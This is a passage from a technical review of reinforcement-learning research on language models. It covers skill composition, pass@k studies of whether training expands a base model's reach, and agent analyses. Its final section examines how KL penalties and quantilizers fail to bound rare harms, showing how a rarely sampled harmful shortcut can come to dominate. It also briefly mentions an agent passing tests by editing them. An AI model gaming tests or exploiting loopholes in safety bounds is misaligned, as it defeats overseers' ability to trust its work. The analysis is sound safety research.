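The new skill also helped with Countdown. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basics of both tasks, then applied reinforcement learning only to the string task. The model's accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35% when the string training included pairs of functions, but only to about 20% when it used single functions. A model that had practised pairs of string functions but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely at Countdown.

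Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, reached a similar conclusion using invented biographies. They taught Qwen-2.5-1.5B to recall memorised facts and, separately, to use facts given in the prompt. Combined questions required both skills. For example, a prompt might name the new chief editor of a magazine and ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner, which the model had to remember. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions raised accuracy from 35% to 73% on familiar chains of relations, and from 24% to 51% on chains that included a relation absent from the training questions. Models that had learned only one skill improved much less.

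In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar number system with 11 relabelled digits. Some problems asked for the result of a calculation and others for an unknown starting value. They then applied reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, where each problem after the first needed the answer to the one before. Accuracy on these longer chains rose substantially if the fine-tuning had included chains of two, but did not improve at all if it had included only single problems.

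The main experiment supports the same conclusion. A model first learned two methods, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result, and practised each on every kind of problem. Reinforcement learning then trained it to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy on longer problems rose from 47% to 96%. Models trained on only one method reached 58% at best, and none of them developed the other.

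### What separates the experiments

The three studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Taught beforehand | single functions | chains of 2 to 5 facts, all memorised or all in the prompt | single problems of 2 to 5 steps |
| Shortest combination in reinforcement learning | 2 functions | 2 facts | 3 problems |
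| Reinforcement learning problems | 50,000 | 12,800 | 1,024 |
| Effect on combinations | large gain | large gain | no gain |

The most plausible explanation is that the models in the successful experiments could already combine skills some of the time. Yuan and colleagues' model, Llama, already solved 5% of problems with three nested functions, and it solved many with two when given enough attempts. At a 5% success rate, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of including at least one success. Llama had presumably read a great deal of code with nested function calls, so Abdulsalam and colleagues object that the experiment cannot separate learning to compose from amplifying a habit of composing. Cheng and colleagues' model had learned to chain facts within each skill, and it answered at least 24% of the combined questions before reinforcement learning.

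The design in *Select and Improve* made a first success much less likely. Suppose a model passes an answer correctly from one problem to the next 10% of the time and makes no other errors. It would solve 10% of two-problem chains, so 81% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. It would solve only 1% of three-problem chains, so 8% of groups of eight attempts would contain one. For five-problem chains, about one group of eight in 1,250 would. These rates are only illustrative, but the choice of training problems could turn a large gain into none in this way.

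Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested the explanation more directly by giving three small models the same task, which uses two operations on a five-digit string. One rotates the string to the left, and the other adds three to its first digit, with 7 becoming 0. The model has to apply two to four operations in order, including at least one of each. Qu varied the fine-tuning, then applied the same reinforcement learning to all three models. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

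| Taught before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation and 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both and 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both and 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

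All three models could perform both operations almost perfectly after learning them separately, but only Gemma then learned to combine them. Gemma was the smallest of the three, so size does not explain the difference. Qu looked for the reason in the training logs. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had made 64 attempts at each of the 2,000 training problems and solved 6 of the problems at least once. If it solved each of those only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts.

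Two other studies fit this account. Ma and Anand (2026) taught models to write programs from 119 basic operations on coloured grids in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. A model that had seen only one-operation programs produced no correct two-operation program in 512 attempts at each of 500 tasks, and GRPO did not change this. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a small transformer had already practised chains of one and two string operations, but direct reinforcement learning on chains of five never produced a success. The model improved steadily after a short round of fine-tuning on composed examples, some of them imperfect. So some experience with composition is not enough if the training problems are too far beyond it.

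Access to a first success is only part of the explanation. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned other models on a share of the combined questions until their accuracy matched that of the model taught the separate skills. These models had just as many successes to reinforce, yet they gained very little from reinforcement. Ma and Anand found that fine-tuning on two-operation programs did not enable GRPO to extend the skill to three or four operations, even with a curriculum. One possible reason is that 119 operations form thousands of pairs, so a rare success with one pair teaches the model little about the others, whereas Qu's task has only two operations to combine.

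The quality of the composed examples also matters. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is a single operation in Ma and Anand's language, so a model can learn that example without composing anything. After fine-tuning on examples with such shortcuts, an 8-billion-parameter model scored below 1% on new two-operation programs, with 64 attempts at each. It scored 18% when fine-tuned instead on examples that the researchers had screened to rule out shortcuts.

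### Predicting the result from the starting model

Qu proposes measuring two things before training. The first is how often the model completes the whole task within a realistic number of attempts. The second is how reliably it performs each part when given the correct intermediate state, and the score is its reliability on the weakest part.

If both are high, Qu predicts that reinforcement learning will mostly amplify existing solutions, with larger gains in single-attempt accuracy than in pass@k at large k. If the model can do the parts but rarely completes the task, training can teach it to combine them, as long as some of its attempts succeed. If none succeed, the developer needs an easier task, partial rewards or a few examples that combine the parts. If the model can't do some of the parts, the developer should teach those first.

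Qu's results support measuring complete solutions more than testing the parts separately. After learning rotation and 300 combinations, all three models scored almost zero when asked to perform the other operation alone. But they used it correctly inside some combinations, and reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to between 17% and 40%. A model can therefore use a skill in combination even when it fails a test of that skill alone. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning could restore a missing skill through combinations that used it, but not through practice on the skill alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that testing the parts improves predictions based on the rate of complete solutions.

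That rate is easy to underestimate from test problems alone. Gemma failed all 9,600 attempts at the 150 test problems before reinforcement learning, and it succeeded in almost half of its attempts afterwards. The few successes that made this possible occurred on the training problems. A developer who wants to know whether training could produce a particular combination therefore has to sample from the training tasks as well as the test problems. Qu also suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes. If those steps raise success sharply, the model can already carry out most of the procedure and mainly lacks a way to begin it.

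## What repeated sampling shows about the base model's reach

Researchers can test whether reinforcement learning taught a model something new by giving the starting model the same problem hundreds or thousands of times and checking whether it ever succeeds. Because each sample is a whole attempt, the test also captures attempts in which the model works in a careful mode. Researchers have applied the test to mathematics, code and search agents, and reached opposite conclusions.

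### How to read a pass@k curve

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Making exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore make a larger number n, count the successes c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices with no success. With 2 successes in 64 attempts, a random choice of 16 misses both with probability 48/64 × 47/63, or 56%, so pass@16 is 44%. The researchers average this over all the problems and plot it against k. The result is ordinary accuracy at k = 1 and the share of problems that the model solved at least once at k = n.

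If the curves of the starting and trained models converge as k grows, the starting model eventually solves as many problems as the trained one, and training has mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. If the gap widens, the trained model is solving problems that the starting model does not solve within the attempts allowed.

The curves can also cross. Suppose a starting model solves each of 100 problems in 2% of its attempts. Training raises the success rate to 50% on 80 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20. Accuracy on a single attempt rises from 2% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 80%.

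If the gap between the base model and the trained model widens over the tested range of attempts, it may still close with more attempts. Suppose training raises the success rate on some hard problems from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Pass@64 rises from 0.6% to 47%, which looks like a new ability. With 100,000 attempts per problem, both models would solve nearly all of them, and the same training would seem only to have reduced the number of attempts needed.

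### What the test can get wrong

A model that fails a problem 64 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 4.6%, and after 1,024 failures the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Chance also affects which problems count as gained or lost through training. If the base and trained models each solve a problem once in 64 attempts on average, and each gets 64 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the trained model will solve it and a 23% chance that only the base model will.

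In mathematics, a lucky guess can count as a correct solution because the checking program usually checks only the final answer. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Code is harder to guess because it has to pass a set of tests.

Many of these comparisons also start with a model that developers have already tuned, so anything it learned from that tuning counts as already present. Their results therefore provide little evidence of what the model learned from pretraining alone.

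### The case that training only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities. For mathematics, it compares purely pretrained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead when each model had 128 attempts per question. The pattern was the same for code and visual problems, although the starting models in those tests had already undergone instruction tuning or distillation.

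They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and followed it over time. The table gives percentages for the 2,000 competition problems used in training and for 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
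| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By the end of training, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems within 256 attempts than it had before. The loss depends partly on the method and on how long training lasts. In a comparison of six algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model on pass@256, scoring 69.2% to 69.7%.

Lists of the problems solved before and after training suggest that the trained models solved few that the original models could not. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained counterpart solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Among about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

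Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky guesses by reading the reasoning. They removed the AIME 2024 problems that a base model could sometimes answer without any working, which left 18. They then read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These results are reassuring about those problems, but the sample is tiny.

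The evidence is weaker for their further claim that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text's tokens on average, and found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model. But they checked only two problems, and a whole answer can be very improbable even when its perplexity is low.

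The test can detect an expansion when there is one. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions stayed well above its base model at every k tested, so the convergence elsewhere isn't just an artefact of sampling many times. Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might do better with stronger exploration or with agents that interact with an environment over many turns, which they did not test.

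Wu and colleagues made at least 1,024 attempts per problem and counted gains and losses separately. They call a correct answer an *expansion* if its probability rose from at or below a threshold ε before reinforcement learning to above ε afterwards, and a *shrinkage* if its probability fell from above ε to below it. All reasoning that leads to the same correct answer counts as one solution. In practice, they classify a solution by which of the two models found it.

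| Trained model | Found by both | Expansion | Shrinkage | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. Chance would produce both equally often, so it cannot plausibly explain 175 losses against 48 gains, though it could easily explain Phi-4's 23 against 16. About a tenth of the solutions the small OLMo model could reach after training were expansions, compared with 2% or less for the other models. This may be because its starting model had more left to learn.

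A larger sample might recover some of the lost solutions. The same caution applies to expansions. Wu and colleagues trace these to two sources. Some tasks, such as graph colouring, require combining small steps that the starting model could already produce separately. In others, including a dice puzzle, the starting model had some of the ability but often failed to give its answer in the required format.

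### Longer training and stricter grading

One of the models in that table comes from *ProRL* (2025), which had drawn the opposite conclusion. It argues that previous experiments stopped training too soon and covered too narrow a range of tasks. Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider mix of tasks. They kept a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference model, so the penalty did not keep tying the model to its starting point. *ProRL* reports many tasks on which the starting model never succeeded, however often they sampled it, while the trained model succeeded every time.

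Wu and colleagues included tasks that *ProRL* had singled out as difficult, and confirmed gains on some of them, such as colouring graphs with 20 vertices and solving one-dimensional grid puzzles. On other puzzles, such as counting animals' legs or working out family relationships, the trained model lost solutions. Across all non-mathematical tasks, it gained 39 solutions and lost 113. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of problems within 8,192 attempts, while a ProRL model solved 83.3%.

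The two papers' results are more compatible than their conclusions. Long training can make a model reliable on a puzzle it almost never solved before, while the model stops finding solutions to other problems that it used to solve occasionally. Averaging over all tasks hides the improvement, and looking only at the tasks that improved most leaves out the losses.

A different reply is that pass@k gives base models too much credit. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. This metric counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought, the written reasoning before it, are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, and used a separate 8-billion-parameter language model to check each chain of thought several times.

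On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and passed it, as before. When the reasoning had to be correct too, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised their solutions.

The effect was small on two easier sets of problems and absent on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model could already solve or recall most of the easier problems. They attribute the Minerva result to the benchmark's many physics questions and free-form answers, since the training data contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

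The strength of this reply depends on the judge's accuracy. The researchers read cases in which a model had a few correct answers but the judge had rejected all the reasoning, and they agreed that the errors were serious. This check guards against unfair rejections, but it does not test whether the judge was too lenient towards the trained model's polished solutions. Yue and colleagues checked answers by hand and found proportionately fewer lucky guesses from the base model, though they checked only a handful of problems and used a smaller model. Lucky guessing therefore explains part of the base models' strong results on AIME, but it is unclear how much.

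Code gives independent support, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B had a higher pass@k than its starting model on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. Skywork-OR1 had a similar advantage on the newest version, and this advantage came entirely from medium and hard problems. But in the table above, both models have more losses than gains across a much broader set of tasks. Reinforcement learning can therefore seem to extend the same model's reach on one benchmark but not on another.

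### A search agent with a limited number of rounds

A search agent can use what it finds in one search to decide on the next, whereas a model working on a mathematical problem gets no new information along the way. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore extended pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may include up to T rounds of interaction. They varied T from 0 to 5 and sampled 64 attempts per problem at each setting.

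They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already instruction-tuned model. They trained one copy with GRPO on 200 questions, rewarding only correct answers, and trained another to imitate one worked search for each of those questions. The main test used 100 "bridge" questions, which link two facts. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first find out who directed the film. The agent searched a collection of ten paragraphs per question, two of which held the answer.

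| Attempts, with up to five rounds | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.363 | 0.274 | 0.335 |
| 4 | 0.535 | 0.489 | 0.541 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.641 | 0.690 |
| 64 | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.810 |

Contrary to the usual pattern, the model trained by reinforcement learning was slightly worse than the starting model on a single attempt but solved more of the questions within 64 attempts. It solved five questions that the starting model never solved and missed one that the starting model solved.

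That difference could be due to chance. If each of the six questions were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues' control also shows how much these counts can vary. Neither training set contained any mathematics, yet on 100 mathematics problems, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved three that the starting model had missed and missed three that it had solved, while the imitation model solved five more than the starting model. A checkpoint saved 150 steps before the end of reinforcement learning scored only 0.78 on the bridge questions, one question above the starting model.

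The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. Of the ten bridge questions that only one of the two models solved, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine and the imitation model solved one. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, although it is the most striking of several comparisons. Both models learned from the same 200 questions, so the difference probably comes from how they learned.

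Imitation can also extend a model's reach further than reinforcement does. Wu and colleagues found this when they compared the two on a larger set of mathematics problems, also with the same starting model and data. Across six benchmarks with 256 attempts per problem, imitation gained 101 solutions and lost 50, while reinforcement learning with DAPO gained 48 and lost 112. The results probably differ from those on search because the value of imitation depends on what a model imitates. The search demonstrations followed a fixed template, and the model that learned from them became much less varied. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, it produced about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

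Allowing more searches helped the starting model and the one trained by reinforcement learning by the same amount. With one search, the starting model solved 67 of the bridge questions within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 71. With up to five searches, they solved 77 and 81. Neither improved much after two searches. So reinforcement learning did not teach the agent to carry out longer searches. On the five questions that only the trained model solved, the starting model had usually found the right first paragraph but then repeated its question, searched too narrowly or picked out the wrong name.

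Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting. They say training made the model more likely to use existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer, and that some of these became likely enough to appear within 64 attempts. They call this an expansion of capability, while Yue and colleagues would call it better sampling.

### Which parts of an agent's work improve

Comparing how agents work, as well as whether they succeed, gives a better idea of what reinforcement learning changed. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on about 78,000 example runs. Reinforcement learning then raised its average score on four benchmarks from 12.5 to 19.4. They used GPT-5.4 to record which of 60 skills, such as installing a package or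 running a test suite, appeared in the runs on 589 tasks before and after reinforcement learning.

Skills that were rare before training mostly stayed rare. Pairs of skills that had tended to appear in the same tasks still did, with a correlation of 0.83 between the patterns before and after training. The agent's choice of skills for each task changed more. When the researchers measured how similar each pair of tasks was in the skills used, the correlation between the results before and after training was only 0.27. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly changes how an agent selects and combines skills it already has.

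The contrast between 0.83 and 0.27 probably overstates this. Two runs of an unchanged agent at the same task would also differ in the skills they used, and this noise matters less in each skill's total over 589 tasks. A fixed list of 60 skills also cannot reveal a skill that isn't on it.

In a separate test, Yao and colleagues tried to predict a run's success from either the skills it contained or 12 habits, such as checking the result before finishing or repeating a failed command. They measured how often the prediction ranked a successful run above an unsuccessful one, where guessing gives 50%. Predictions from skills scored about 55% both before and after reinforcement learning, while predictions from habits scored 64% before and 74% after.

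Even so, a habit that accompanies success does not necessarily cause it. When the researchers added a reward for checking results before finishing, the agent checked more often but its scores did not improve. Adding a penalty for repetition did improve its scores.

Their most direct evidence that the starting repertoire matters comes from two sets of 13,600 fine-tuning examples, one covering a narrow range of skills and the other a broad range. Models trained on the two sets performed about equally well before reinforcement learning, but the one with broader skills was clearly better afterwards. The initial scores didn't reveal this difference in what reinforcement learning could build on.

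In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) located the gains in search agents by letting the starting and trained models share a single run. They divided the work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and writing the final answer. Either model could take each role, so they ran all 16 combinations on the same questions with live searches. They then calculated each role's Shapley value, which is the average gain in accuracy from switching that role to the trained model, taken over every order in which the four roles could be switched.

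Better search queries accounted for at most 16% of the gain in any model. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, whose accuracy on single-fact questions rose from 15.8% to 45.2%, reasoning accounted for 70% of the gain and queries for 6%. This agrees with Zhai and colleagues' finding that the starting model assigned lower probability to the trained agent's reasoning than to its searches.

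Some of the apparent improvement in answering was better formatting. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, the final answer accounted for 38% of the gain under strict marking, but about −5% when Chandradevan and colleagues also accepted correct answers in other forms. The trained agents also had not learned to judge when they had enough evidence. In the two pairs of models the researchers tested, always making the same number of searches worked about as well as letting the agent decide when to stop.

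The gain from combining components was clearest in Llama-3.2-3B. When the trained model did only the reasoning, accuracy on single-fact questions rose by 0.1 points, and when it made only the search decisions, accuracy fell by 2.5. When it did both, accuracy rose by 6.4 points. Adding its queries brought the gain to 13.8, although those queries alone had added just 2.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from choices that worked well together. These figures all measure accuracy on a single attempt, so they cannot show whether the starting model would ever have made the same choices in one run.

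### Which kinds of newness the tests can detect

None of these experiments can find strictly new behaviour, because a softmax model gives every possible output some probability. Zhai and colleagues define capability expansion as solving a problem that the starting model cannot solve with any number of attempts. That definition is close to strict newness, but 64 attempts can only provide evidence about whether a behaviour is new in practice.

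Pass@k measures practical newness, at least for correct answers. For most of the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested, reinforcement learning seldom brought new answers within reach and more often lost answers the base model could reach. The puzzles in *ProRL* and the coding results of Wen and colleagues are reasonable evidence that it sometimes adds new ones. The AIME results strengthen this evidence if the judge is trustworthy, but the gain of five bridge questions adds very little. The rewrite grammar of Abdulsalam and colleagues remains a clearer case.

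Pass@k is a poor test for behaviour that is new in combination because it scores only the result, not how the model reached it. If both models solve a problem, they get the same score even when the trained one uses a procedure that the starting model never produced. An agent that learns to pass tests by editing them would even appear to have gained the ability to fix the code. The terminal-agent study and *CO-GRAFT* give more direct evidence about this kind of novelty, and both suggest that the trained models combined familiar parts in different ways. To establish that a whole procedure was new, researchers would have to search the starting model's runs for it, including runs that reached the wrong answer.

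## What staying close to the base model does and does not guarantee

No developer can test a trained agent for every rare harm. Keeping the agent close to a base model that almost never causes harm can provide some assurance, depending on how the developer measures closeness. A limit on how much more likely any single trajectory can become guarantees the same limit on how much more likely harm can become, but few agents trained for long tasks could stay within it. Developers far more often use KL divergence, which allows very large increases in the probability of rare behaviour.

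### A limit on every trajectory

Suppose training makes no trajectory more than C times as likely as it was under the base model. The probability of a harm is the sum of the probabilities of the trajectories that cause it, so

P_trained(harm) = Σ P_trained(τ) ≤ C × Σ P_base(τ) = C × P_base(harm)

where both sums cover the harmful trajectories. Expected harm obeys the same limit when some harms are worse than others. The bound holds whatever the reward was, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance what the harm might be. It does assume that both models face the same tasks and tools.

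Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) describes an agent designed to meet such a limit. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a human might take. Applied to whole runs with q = 0.001, it picks from the best-scoring 0.1% of the base model's runs. Each of those runs becomes 1,000 times as likely, and the probability of every other run drops to zero. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the general rule that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so C = 1/q. If the base model causes harm in one run in 10^9, the quantilizer causes it in at most one in 10^6, and reaches that rate only if every harmful run scores in the top 0.1%.

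The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. A base model that causes harm once in a thousand runs could cause it in every run after the same selection. A developer would need about three billion harmless runs to show with 95% confidence that the base rate of harm is below 10^-9. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises similar doubts about where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. It adds that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to build a successor that also quantilizes.

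Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on what the score leaves out. Taylor's version covers scores that omit only harms. If a score can also omit unlimited benefits, large benefits can offset large harms in the average of the human demonstrations, and the quantilizer may select the runs that contain the harms. Carey tested quantilizers on a car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a deliberately flawed score. They did better on the true measure of performance than agents trained to maximise the flawed score. Only the hopping-robot quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation of the demonstrations, and on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

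### Why the limit fails for the database agent

In the twenty-decision example, training makes the full sequence about 8 × 10^19 times as likely. With C that large, the bound for a harm with a one-in-a-billion base rate is 8 × 10^10, which rules nothing out, since no probability exceeds 1. The bound would restrict only harms with a base rate below about 10^-20.

A smaller C would keep the bound informative but prevent the agent from learning the task. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could raise the chance of completing all 20 decisions from 10^-20 to at most 10^-17. Quantilizing each decision separately doesn't solve this, because with q = 0.1 each choice can become up to ten times as likely, which allows a factor of 10^20 over a run of 20 choices. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the research institute where Taylor worked, notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated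 games.

The guarantee is strongest when training has the least to add, so it is much stronger if the base model already has a careful mode. In that case, training raises success from 0.36% to 82% and makes any pattern of decisions at most about 228 times more likely. If nothing else about the runs changes, the probability of a one-in-a-billion harm can rise to at most 2.3 × 10^-7.

An empty bound is not evidence that the agent is dangerous. The exact relationship is

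P_trained(harm) = P_base(harm) × (average ratio over the base model's harmful runs)

If training makes harmful runs rarer, harm falls, no matter how much more likely some harmless runs become. But a developer who has never seen a harmful run cannot measure the ratio of such a run's probability after training to its probability before. The developer cannot use ratios from successful runs instead, because those include changes of wording that may have nothing to do with harm.

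### What a KL budget allows

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the trained model's runs. It can stay small even when the ratio is very large for a few runs.

To see how much a budget allows, divide all trajectories into those that contain some event and those that don't. Let the event's probability be p before training and r afterwards. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) writes out the exact decomposition: the KL divergence for the whole trajectory equals a two-outcome term plus the divergences within each of the two groups, weighted by r and 1 − r. Those divergences cannot be negative, so

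KL(P_trained ‖ P_base) ≥ r ln(r/p) + (1−r) ln((1−r)/(1−p))

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the same kind of inequality for any grouping of a model's responses. The two sides are equal when training multiplies the probability of every run with the event by r/p and the probability of every other run by (1−r)/(1−p). This raises the event's probability from p to r with the smallest possible departure from the base model.

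If p is 10^-9 and the budget for the whole trajectory is 2 nats, r can rise to 0.114, where the first term is about 2.11 and the second about −0.11. A harm that occurred once in a billion runs could therefore occur in about 11% of runs. Over a run of 10,000 tokens, this budget averages 0.0002 nats per token.

Making the event much rarer under the base model helps surprisingly little. If p is 10^-18, the same 2 nats still allow r to reach about 5.3%. A density-ratio bound would have fallen a billionfold, but KL depends on the logarithm of the increase from p to r, which has only doubled.

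KL divergence discards information that can greatly tighten the limit on a rare harm. The careful-mode agent's KL divergence from the base model is about 5.1 nats. For a harm with a one-in-a-billion probability under the base model, that figure alone guarantees only that the probability under the agent is at most about 27%. Knowing also that no trajectory became more than 228 times as likely lowers the limit to 2.3 × 10^-7.

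### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers usually set a price on KL divergence instead of a fixed budget. They train the policy q to maximise

J(q) = E_q[R] − β KL(q ‖ p₀)

where p₀ is the reference policy, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is the reweighting given in the opening section:

q\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant. To see why it is the best, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives R = β ln(q\*/p₀) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

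J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q ‖ q\*)

Only the last term depends on q. It is zero when q = q\* and negative otherwise. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, even if the model loses its fluency and variety as a result.

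Z cancels in the ratio of two outputs' probabilities, so their odds change by a factor of exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in reward. Suppose a harmful shortcut has a reward of 1 and every other output has a reward of 0. With β at 0.05, the shortcut's odds grow by a factor of e^20, or about 4.9 × 10^8. If its probability was 10^-9 in the base model, it rises to about 33%. This increases the average reward by about 0.33, slightly more than the added penalty of 0.05 × 6.1 nats, or about 0.31.

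The result is very sensitive to β:

| β | Growth in odds | Shortcut that starts at 10^-9 | Shortcut that starts at 10^-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 × 10^4 | 0.002% | 2 × 10^-16 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 33% | 5 × 10^-12 |
| 0.04 | 7.2 × 10^10 | 98.6% | 7 × 10^-10 |
| 0.03 | 3 × 10^14 | over 99.9% | 3 × 10^-6 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10^43 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At the optimum, the shortcut becomes the dominant behaviour once β falls below roughly 1/ln(1/p), which is 0.048 for a behaviour with a starting probability of 10^-9. Training may never reach this optimum if the model never samples the shortcut, though a curriculum can remove that obstacle.

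A strong enough penalty does guarantee a limit on how much more likely any output can become. When rewards range from 0 to 1, no output at the optimum is more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before, which is only 2.7 times when β = 1. But that penalty would also keep a useful behaviour that starts at 10% from rising above about 23%.

GRPO makes β harder to interpret because it divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards but does not divide the penalty. With rewards of 0 and 1, that standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the weight of reward relative to the penalty, and increases it further when successes are rare. Consistent with this, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that runs with both the division and a penalty of β = 1 needed about as many successful groups as runs with neither.

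### Why odd behaviour is cheap in unfamiliar situations

So far we have taken the harm's base rate as given. Cohen and colleagues argue that a good predictor of humans will assign some inhuman behaviour a higher probability than one might expect.

The formal argument concerns an ideal predictor that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how trusted humans act, with more weight for shorter ones. One hypothesis might predict ordinary human conduct, and a second might add the clause "but after event E, do whatever maximises reward." If E has never happened, both have made identical predictions, so past data cannot favour either. The second gets less weight only because it is longer. If the clause adds 20 bits, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the first's weight.

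A reinforcement-learning agent can exploit that one-in-a-million probability by behaving as the altered hypothesis predicts once E has occurred. The whole policy's KL divergence from the predictor is at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14 nats, however long the agent continues, because the predictor soon assigns high probability to that behaviour. The 20 bits are only an illustration. In the theorem, the bound depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event, the reward and a few other quantities.

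More training data barely helps. Events in the added data are no longer unprecedented, but simple new ones keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found with road conditions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

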